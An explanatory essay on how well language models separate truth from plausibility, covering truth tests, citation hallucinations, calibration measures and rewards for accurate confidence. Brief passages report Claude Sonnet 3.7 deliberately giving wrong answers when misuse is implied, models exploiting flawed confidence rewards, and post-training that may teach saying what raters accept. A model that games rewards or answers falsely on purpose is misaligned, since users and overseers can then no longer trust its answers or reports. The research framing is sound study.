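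The prompt began with labelled statements that were obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan" with the label "False". The test statements were 287 surprising truths, such as the fact that silver conducts electricity better than copper, and 277 common misconceptions, such as the belief that frogs are reptiles. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" after each statement. A model that judged statements by whether they sounded true would do badly on both sets.

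Even after training on trillions of tokens, the models moved back and forth between answers that followed the truth and answers that followed what sounds true. The most extreme change Wen and colleagues report comes from a different test, in which the answers to the sample arithmetic problems happen to run 1, 2, 3 and the model has to solve the next problem instead of continuing the series. The larger OLMo3 got 81 percent right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion.

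Such changes do not look like noise, because the models' scores on ten common datasets stayed stable over the same period and one further training step hardly changed the probabilities in the researchers' tests. The researchers suspect that general and shallow methods compete for a model's limited capacity, and that its recent training text determines which prevails. They were able to stabilize the results of the arithmetic test by choosing the training text accordingly, but they call this experiment preliminary and did not report a similar one for truth.

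The model may instead have followed the wrong rule in the truth test, because the examples in the prompt fit both "say whether the statement is true" and "say whether it sounds true". A model that follows the second rule may still have stored the fact about silver. Adding a few surprising truths to the examples would help distinguish this from ignorance, because only the first rule would then fit. Training examples for probes are ambiguous in the same way when truth and popular belief agree on all of them.

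The test also separates truth from resemblance to other true statements better than it separates truth from how often a claim appears in text. The fact about silver sounds odd to many people, but physics textbooks state it and few texts say the opposite, so a model could get it right by recalling the more common version. Success on surprising truths therefore shows that a model can do more than judge by how plausible a statement sounds, but not that it can reject a falsehood most of its sources repeat. The misconceptions are a harder test of this, although a misconception that people often correct may appear in text mostly as an example of a mistake.

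### Judging a statement on request

Assistants do much better than this on ordinary facts. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on how they handle facts and beliefs, and the team extended the work to 24 models in a 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They started with 1,000 sentences on ten subjects (Dolan, 2025, *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*). Half were facts from sources such as Britannica and NASA. The other half were the same facts with a key detail changed, so the two halves come close to a set of matched pairs.

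The table shows how often models judged the sentences correctly, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). "Newer" means GPT-4o (May 2024) and later models.

| Models | True statements judged correctly (%) | False statements judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 84.8 | 71.5 |
| Newer | 91.1 | 91.5 |

Older models tended to accept statements whether they were true or false. GPT-3.5 recognised nearly 90 percent of the true statements but fewer than half of the false ones. It still accepted true statements more often than false ones, so it could distinguish them to some extent. Among the newer models, OpenAI's o1 did slightly better on false statements (98.2 percent) than on true ones (94.4 percent).

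These are good results for systems said to be unable to tell truth from plausibility, but this test is easier than the one with surprising truths. A fact from an encyclopedia usually appears in many places, while the version with a changed detail may appear nowhere, so a model could do well by picking the more familiar version.

The same study had a user state a belief and then ask whether he or she held it. The right answer is yes even if the belief is false. Dolan reports that GPT-4o answered correctly for 98.2 percent of true beliefs but only 64.4 percent of false ones, and that DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent. This weakness partly counts in the models' favour, because they often corrected the user's mistake instead of confirming that the user believed it.

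A model that could not tell true from false would treat true and false beliefs alike. The drop shows that these models respond to the difference, even in a task where they should ignore it. Sobieszek and Price's account would suggest the opposite, since it holds that nothing makes a model favor the actual world. Here the models revert to the facts even when the question is only about what someone thinks.

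Newer models got 95 percent of the questions right when the false belief belonged to someone else, such as Mary, but 62.6 percent when it belonged to the user. They can evidently often keep a belief apart from a fact. James Zou, the study's senior author, takes the errors as a sign that models lack a good picture of the user's mind. A habit of correcting users, acquired in post-training, would explain the gap more simply, and the researchers also suspect that training for accuracy has pushed models too far toward correcting users.

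The answers also depended on wording. When the question changed from "Do I believe" to "Do I really believe", the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on false beliefs fell from 94.2 to 63.6 percent. This drop doesn't clearly show that the model misunderstood the question, because people may also hear "really" as an invitation to reconsider. But a test that uses only one phrasing can make a model look much better or worse than it is.

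### Real sources and invented contents

A model that correctly judges finished statements may still produce false ones when it writes freely. For *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model asked a follow-up question after each of the first two answers. The tested models had to support their claims with citations, except in programming.

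To check the answers, the researchers used a program that picks out individual claims, looks up the cited sources and reads them in full where possible. It then checks that the source exists as described and that it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited a real paper about a set of factual questions and wrote that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but according to the paper, the answers should not change over time.

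Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without web search. The first column of results shows the average hallucination rate across all four fields. The other columns show the two kinds of failure in the research questions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Web search | Hallucinations, all fields | Wrong reference, research | Claim not supported by source, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
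| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | no | 53.8 | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | yes | 38.2 | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 60.0 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 30.2 | 7.0 | 29.5 |

Search nearly eliminated invented references but helped less with what the models said about real ones. This makes sense if a paper's title appears on many web pages while its details appear only in the paper. The models could not open PDF files directly from the links they found, so they often had a title and a summary but not the text. They then filled in plausible details, as GPT-3 had done with John Prescott's birthplace. With search, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming (29.0 percent, compared with 25.7 percent without it), as did GPT-5.2 on legal cases.

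These percentages can include true statements as well as false ones. If a model wrote that Canberra is the capital of Australia but cited an unrelated book, the claim would count as a hallucination. The programming figures are not comparable with the rest, because one invented function makes a whole answer count as wrong. The checking program also makes mistakes. It agreed with two human annotators on 87.9 percent of their judgements about whether a source supported a claim, while the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5 percent.

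The questions were deliberately hard. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1 percent correctly. On a test of long answers about well-documented topics, GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of around 1 percent even without web search. How often a language model is wrong depends heavily on how much has been written about the subject and how much detail the answer requires. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so the figures describe the state of the art at the beginning of 2026.

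Mistakes also led to further mistakes. In the fields that required citations, the error rate rose from the first answer to the third, and between 3 and 20 percent of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. A language model predicts each answer from the preceding text, which includes its own earlier errors. In programming, the error rate fell, apparently because the questions became narrower as the conversation went on.

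Fan and colleagues tested more directly whether models respond to anything beyond a shared pattern. They asked identically worded short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and the rest invented. The models declined to answer more often when the work was invented, and gave false answers more often when it was real but obscure, so they were not responding only to the form of the question. The researchers suggest that the training text contains enough about an obscure work to encourage a guess, but not enough to make it right.

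### Does "truthfully" mean truthfully?

Sobieszek and Price's comparison of "truthfully" with "here" is apt, but it doesn't support their conclusion. Someone who understands "here" works out from the situation which place the speaker means. Likewise, someone who understands "truthfully" applies it to the detective's world when discussing a detective novel, and to the actual world when a friend asks about Australia. A model should be judged on whether it picks the right world, and by this standard the assistants that correctly judge nine out of ten factual statements are doing fairly well.

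They might do this without having learned what "truthfully" means. Perhaps the word only makes a model write like a careful author, who hedges, denies rumours and often begins with "No". Careful authors are right more often than careless ones, so this style would raise the model's score on a test about popular errors. But it would lower the score on surprising truths, because a sceptic who didn't know the facts would deny that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there.

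The two test sets that Wen and colleagues used could therefore distinguish between the two possibilities. Suppose a model correctly judges 60 out of 100 misconceptions and 60 out of 100 surprising truths without any instruction. If asking for the truth merely makes it reject 15 more statements in each set, its scores become 75 and 45, and the average stays at 60. If both scores rise, scepticism can't be the explanation. With misconceptions alone, as in *TruthfulQA*, an increase of 15 could have either cause.

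A second test would separate truth from style by asking a model for a true answer in the voice of a gossip columnist and a false one in the voice of an encyclopedia. If the answers were true or false as requested, regardless of the voice, the model would be responding to "true" as more than a request for a certain tone.

The results on belief already provide something similar. Newer models usually rejected a false statement when asked whether it was true, and usually answered yes when asked whether Mary believed it. The false claim had the same style in both questions, so its style cannot explain the different answers. This is only moderate evidence, because the model can read Mary's belief in the prompt but has to supply the facts itself.

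A model can give a false answer even when it has understood the request and has learned the fact. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes Claude Sonnet 3.7 giving wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implies that the user wants to misuse the answer. A test that counts only right and wrong answers would record this as ignorance.

In post-training, developers reward answers that human raters accept as true, so a model may learn to say what a careful rater would accept rather than what is true. The two differ only when careful people are wrong, so a model's correct answers about settled facts can't show which it has learned.

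But children also learn the word "true" from people who are sometimes mistaken, and nobody concludes that a child's "true" means "what my parents think". One reason is that the child will say her parents were wrong when she sees evidence against them. A similar test would give a model good evidence against something that most sources and raters accept, such as a scan of a birth record that contradicts every reference book. A model that had learned only what careful people say would be expected to keep agreeing with the books. To pass the test, a model would also have to reject poor evidence, since one that changed its verdict whenever a user objected would only be agreeing with the user instead.

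## Whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right

A model can answer a question with high or low confidence. If its confidence is low whenever it is wrong, a user can disregard the low-confidence answers and rely on the rest. Whether that works depends on the model's calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Discrimination is how much higher its confidence is for right answers than for wrong ones.

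### Calibration without discrimination

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days for which she predicted a 70 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. To check a language model in the same way, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

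Here is an invented example with 100 answers in three bins.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.07. This value depends partly on how researchers draw the bins, so figures from different studies are not strictly comparable.

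A model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still be unable to tell true from false. Suppose it assigns a 50 percent chance of being true to every statement in 100 matched pairs, each with one true and one false statement. Half the statements are true, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but it gives both statements in each pair the same probability.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC. To draw the curve, researchers accept every answer whose confidence is above some threshold and plot the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted. They repeat this for every threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than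 chance, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

In the table, 69 answers are right and 31 are wrong, which makes 2,139 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,092 pairs, and the two are tied in 685. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,092 + 342.5) / 2,139, or 0.67. The model that gives every answer 50 percent confidence has an AUROC of 0.5.

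A model can also have the opposite problem. If it gives every true statement 99 percent and every false one 98 percent, it has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated. Anyone who noticed the pattern could fix this by treating 99 percent as "true" and 98 percent as "false". Poor discrimination is a more serious fault, because no such correction can separate true statements from false ones when the model gives them all 50 percent.

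A third measure, the Brier score, reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the undecided model scores 0.25.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer's tokens. This works best for multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where each answer is a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) stress in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that the model has to see the options before it answers. Otherwise the probability is split between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", although they are the same answer.

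Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from how often its repeated answers agree. They ask the same question many times, group the answers by meaning, and calculate the share in the largest group. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital answers "Canberra" three times, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" twice and "Sydney" three times. No single wording accounts for more than 30 percent of the answers, but 70 percent of them mean Canberra. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to reduce long answers to short ones and group them.

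Finally, one can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model predicts this percentage as it would any other text, and nothing forces the result to follow the rules of probability. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) added up models' confidence in the four options of a multiple-choice question. Only one option could be right, so the total should have been 100 percent. Depending on the method, the average total was between about 135 and 243 percent when the user proposed the answers, and between 198 and 315 percent when the answers appeared as the model's own. Methods that did not use stated percentages had the same problem.

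Stated confidence can still separate right answers from wrong ones well. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions. The confidence the models stated with their answers had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further answers. These figures are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight errors. The stated confidence also depended on the wording of the request. Asking about the same answers with equivalent prompts changed it by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, which would have reversed 4 to 9 percent of decisions under a rule that accepted only answers with confidence above 0.8.

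On an unusual task, a model's stated confidence can be almost useless for predicting whether it is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could identify a young author's answer. The correlation between stated confidence and being right was only 0.119 for Claude Fable 5. It was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, which were on average more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 hardly varied its confidence, which averaged 88 percent. The study covers one narrow task, but it shows that good results on trivia may not carry over to other subjects.

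### Base models and assistants

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with size. It remained good on *TruthfulQA*, which includes questions about popular misconceptions, as long as the model could see the options.

A model can choose among options just by comparing them. To test whether a model could judge an answer without comparing it to others, the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell considerably, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. But when they showed the largest model one proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false, the model was again well calibrated, although overconfident when nearly certain.

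Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers people had written. Without sample questions in the prompt, the probability a model gave to "True" was usually close to 50 percent, so it was little help in separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding sample questions improved the calibration, and showing the model several of its other answers to the same question improved its judgement of short answers. Answers that the largest model rated more than 50 percent likely to be true were right much more often than its answers overall.

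The researchers also briefly tested an assistant that Anthropic had trained with human feedback. It was badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. That temperature turns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for two options into about 0.76 and 0.24. The adjustment leaves the same option ahead, so post-training had mostly exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it.

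In its 2023 technical report, OpenAI described a similar change in GPT-4. The report's charts for multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why predicting text should make a base model calibrated. If a model assigns 70 percent probability to its preferred answer on many questions but is right only 60 percent of the time, lowering its confidence to 60 percent on those questions would reduce its average loss. Training works to reduce this loss, so a model should make the adjustment if it is easy to learn.

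This adjustment is easy only if the model can predict which answer it will reach before it starts writing. To give all the sentences that mean "Canberra" a total probability of 60 percent, the model has to adjust the probability of the first word, and "The" could begin an answer naming Canberra or another city. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove one part of this explanation, partially prove the others, and test its predictions in experiments.

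The researchers ran more than 650 experiments with trivia and mathematics questions on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They usually took 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. For these models, calibration was unrelated to accuracy, so a weak model could be about as well calibrated as a strong one, with lower confidence in more of its answers.

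Models were no longer well calibrated in mathematics when they reasoned step by step, as the explanation predicts, because a model usually can't predict what answer its reasoning will reach. Base models became underconfident. On school mathematics problems, for example, their most common answer was almost always right but appeared in well under 100 percent of attempts.

Many assistants were overconfident, which also fits the explanation, because it assumes training with the cross-entropy loss and post-training often uses a different one. In a comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models, the base model and a version trained on sample responses with the cross-entropy loss were better calibrated than a version trained further to favour preferred responses over rejected ones.

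Post-training does not always harm calibration. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), the post-trained versions of Qwen3 had lower ECEs and higher AUROCs than the base versions at every model size tested and with all three ways of measuring confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that post-training usually harms calibration because developers aim for accuracy and do not measure calibration. If so, developers can avoid the damage, and they can also repair some of it afterwards. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small base model to correct GPT-4o's confidence, which reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2 to 7.0 percent.

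### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers often train models to reason with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as an answer the model had good reason to give. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence q along with its answer, and changed the reward to

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second part is the Brier score for one answer.

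If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals p. With p = 0.6, stating 60 percent gives an expected reward of 0.36, while claiming certainty gives 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. The highest expected reward for an answer is p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A logarithmic penalty also favours accurate confidence, but it can reward a model more for a deliberately wrong answer than for a real attempt. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right, stated with 50 percent confidence, would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.693, or −0.193. The model could earn 0 by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and stating zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit flawed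 rewards for confidence on practical datasets.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require information from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. They then tested the model on new questions of this kind and on six other datasets, including some on trivia and mathematics.

| Method | Accuracy, similar questions (%) | ECE, similar questions | AUROC, similar questions | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
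|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, token probabilities | 63.0 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Reward for accurate confidence | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The second row shows the figures we would expect from a model that assigned 100 percent confidence to every answer. It would be right 63 percent of the time, giving an ECE of 0.37, and its confidence would be the same whether an answer was right or wrong.

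The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on similar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. The gain in discrimination is less clear. On those questions, the ordinary model's token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than the new model's stated confidence did, but on the other datasets the new model did better. At an AUROC of 0.68 or 0.69, many wrong answers still get more confidence than right ones.

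Later researchers have built on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, before it gives its final answer.

### Accuracy or mere consistency

Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest model to estimate, from a trivia question alone, the chance that it would answer correctly. It reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, the AUROC was only 0.606 for completing stories and 0.687 for writing computer programs. For arithmetic, the AUROC was 0.928, so the model ranked the questions well, but the probabilities it gave were inaccurate, with a Brier score of 0.194. Training on arithmetic and the other tasks as well reduced that score to 0.042.

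The researchers warn that such a model may learn which questions are hard in general rather than what it knows itself. They tested this with two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own performance than the other's, so the estimates did not depend only on general difficulty.

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined more closely what this training teaches. They trained ten models to predict their accuracy, defined as the probability a model gave to the correct option, on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made their predictions before answering and without writing out their reasoning. Before training, stated confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation averaged 0.73 on topics outside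 the training data.

The researchers then compared this trained confidence with the consistency of the model's answers:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always chooses the same one. It does not depend on which option is correct.

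Suppose a question about Australia's capital has four options, and a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its accuracy is 0.97 and its consistency is 0.88. If another model gives Sydney 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is still 0.88.

On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was high for many questions that the model nearly always got wrong. With four options, it never fell below 25 percent, although the model's chance of giving the correct option was often lower. On arithmetic, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

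This is probably because the arithmetic test questions resembled the training questions, while the medical ones covered new specialties. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence also followed consistency. In general, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree does not detect errors that it repeats confidently. A model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital is as consistent as one that always names Canberra. In Meyer and colleagues' small study, three further answers all agreed with the original answer for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. A model is especially likely to repeat errors that it draws from memory, such as GPT-3's about John Prescott.

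On inputs similar to their training data, models can learn to predict errors that checking for consistency would miss. But Yax and colleagues compare this ability to that of an outside observer who learns how well someone performs in each subject. A person who knows that a friend is bad at geography can doubt the friend's claim about Australia without knowing anything about Australia.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect its own errors of this kind, because it may be as confident in a false belief as in a true one. Their experiments do not establish this, because the models were fairly small and had to make their predictions before they had an answer to examine. A model that can write out its reasoning might write that parliament sits in Canberra and then revise its answer, though this would not help with an isolated fact such as a birthday.

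### Why tests reward guessing

Even a model with good confidence estimates may not use them to decide when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a probability p of being right then earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none. Of the ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might still score it below an answer containing some false statements.

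They propose that the instructions should include a confidence threshold t. A wrong answer would then cost t / (1 − t) points, and "I don't know" would still earn 0. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). At that threshold, an answer with an 80 percent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70 percent chance loses 0.2, so the model should decline to give it.

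This proposal is closely related to Damani and colleagues' reward. A model that states a confidence of q should answer at every threshold t below q and decline at every threshold above it. Averaging its scores over all thresholds, with weight 2(1 − t), gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, exactly as in Damani and colleagues' formula. Training a model to state accurate percentages can therefore be equivalent to training it to abstain at the right times.

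In a summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. The first four columns of figures in the table come from that comparison, and the last two are calculated from them. All figures are per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score, 1 point off per wrong answer | Score, 3 points off per wrong answer |
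|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than the newer model, but it was also wrong nearly three times as often. If each wrong answer lost more than about 0.04 points, the newer model would score higher.

If the newer model would otherwise have answered about as well as o4-mini, declining 52 percent of the questions at random would have left it with about 12 right answers. It had 22, so it seems to have mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, which requires some ability to recognise them. But the two models may have learned different facts, so a better test would compare one model with and without permission to decline. OpenAI's earlier *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason before answering, declined more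 questions than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. It suggests that reasoning may help them recognise when they don't know an answer.

Abstaining does not require a capable model. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to work out which questions it can answer.

One objection is that a model can abstain too often. Kate Soule, who directs product management for IBM's Granite models, said on a podcast quoted by IBM Think that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything is not very useful either. The table supports her point, because such a model would score 0 and beat both OpenAI models once the penalty for a wrong answer reached one point. The penalties are not quite fair to the models, though, because nobody had told them about a penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions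 to state the threshold so that a model can adjust to it.

Their explanation of the cause is also less certain than their arithmetic. They show that tests reward guessing but not that changing the tests would reduce it, and they acknowledge that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. OpenAI produced a model that abstains much more while the popular tests still rewarded guessing, so developers don't have to wait for the tests to change.

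Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, told IBM Think that penalizing "I don't know" less while the base model is still learning to predict text could have undesirable consequences, because nobody fully understands why the current training method works so well.

Better grading also cannot give a model the ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Penalizing wrong answers helps only where the model is already less confident in them than in its right answers.

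### What calibration implies about true and false

A model can be calibrated without being able to tell true statements from false ones, for example by giving both statements in every matched pair a 50 percent chance of being true. Calibration at higher levels of confidence does require that ability, because a calibrated model that gives one statement in each of 100 matched pairs an 80 percent chance of being the true one must be right about roughly 80 of the pairs.

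On multiple-choice questions, Kadavath and colleagues' largest models often gave one option a much higher probability than the others, and were right about as often as those probabilities implied. A model that had learned nothing favouring the right option could be calibrated only by giving every option the same probability. The results are therefore hard to reconcile with Sobieszek and Price's premise that text contains no mark of truth, at least for the subjects in these tests.

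But calibration is a property of a set of answers, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is right. If a model gives 1,000 answers with 95 percent confidence and 950 are right, it is perfectly calibrated at that level, yet the 50 wrong answers could include every popular misconception in the test. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation implies that a model will make such confident errors where the training text is wrong, because the loss rewards it for matching what people write. For example, a model that is calibrated overall can still be 95 percent sure of a wrong date if every reference book copied it from the same mistaken biography.
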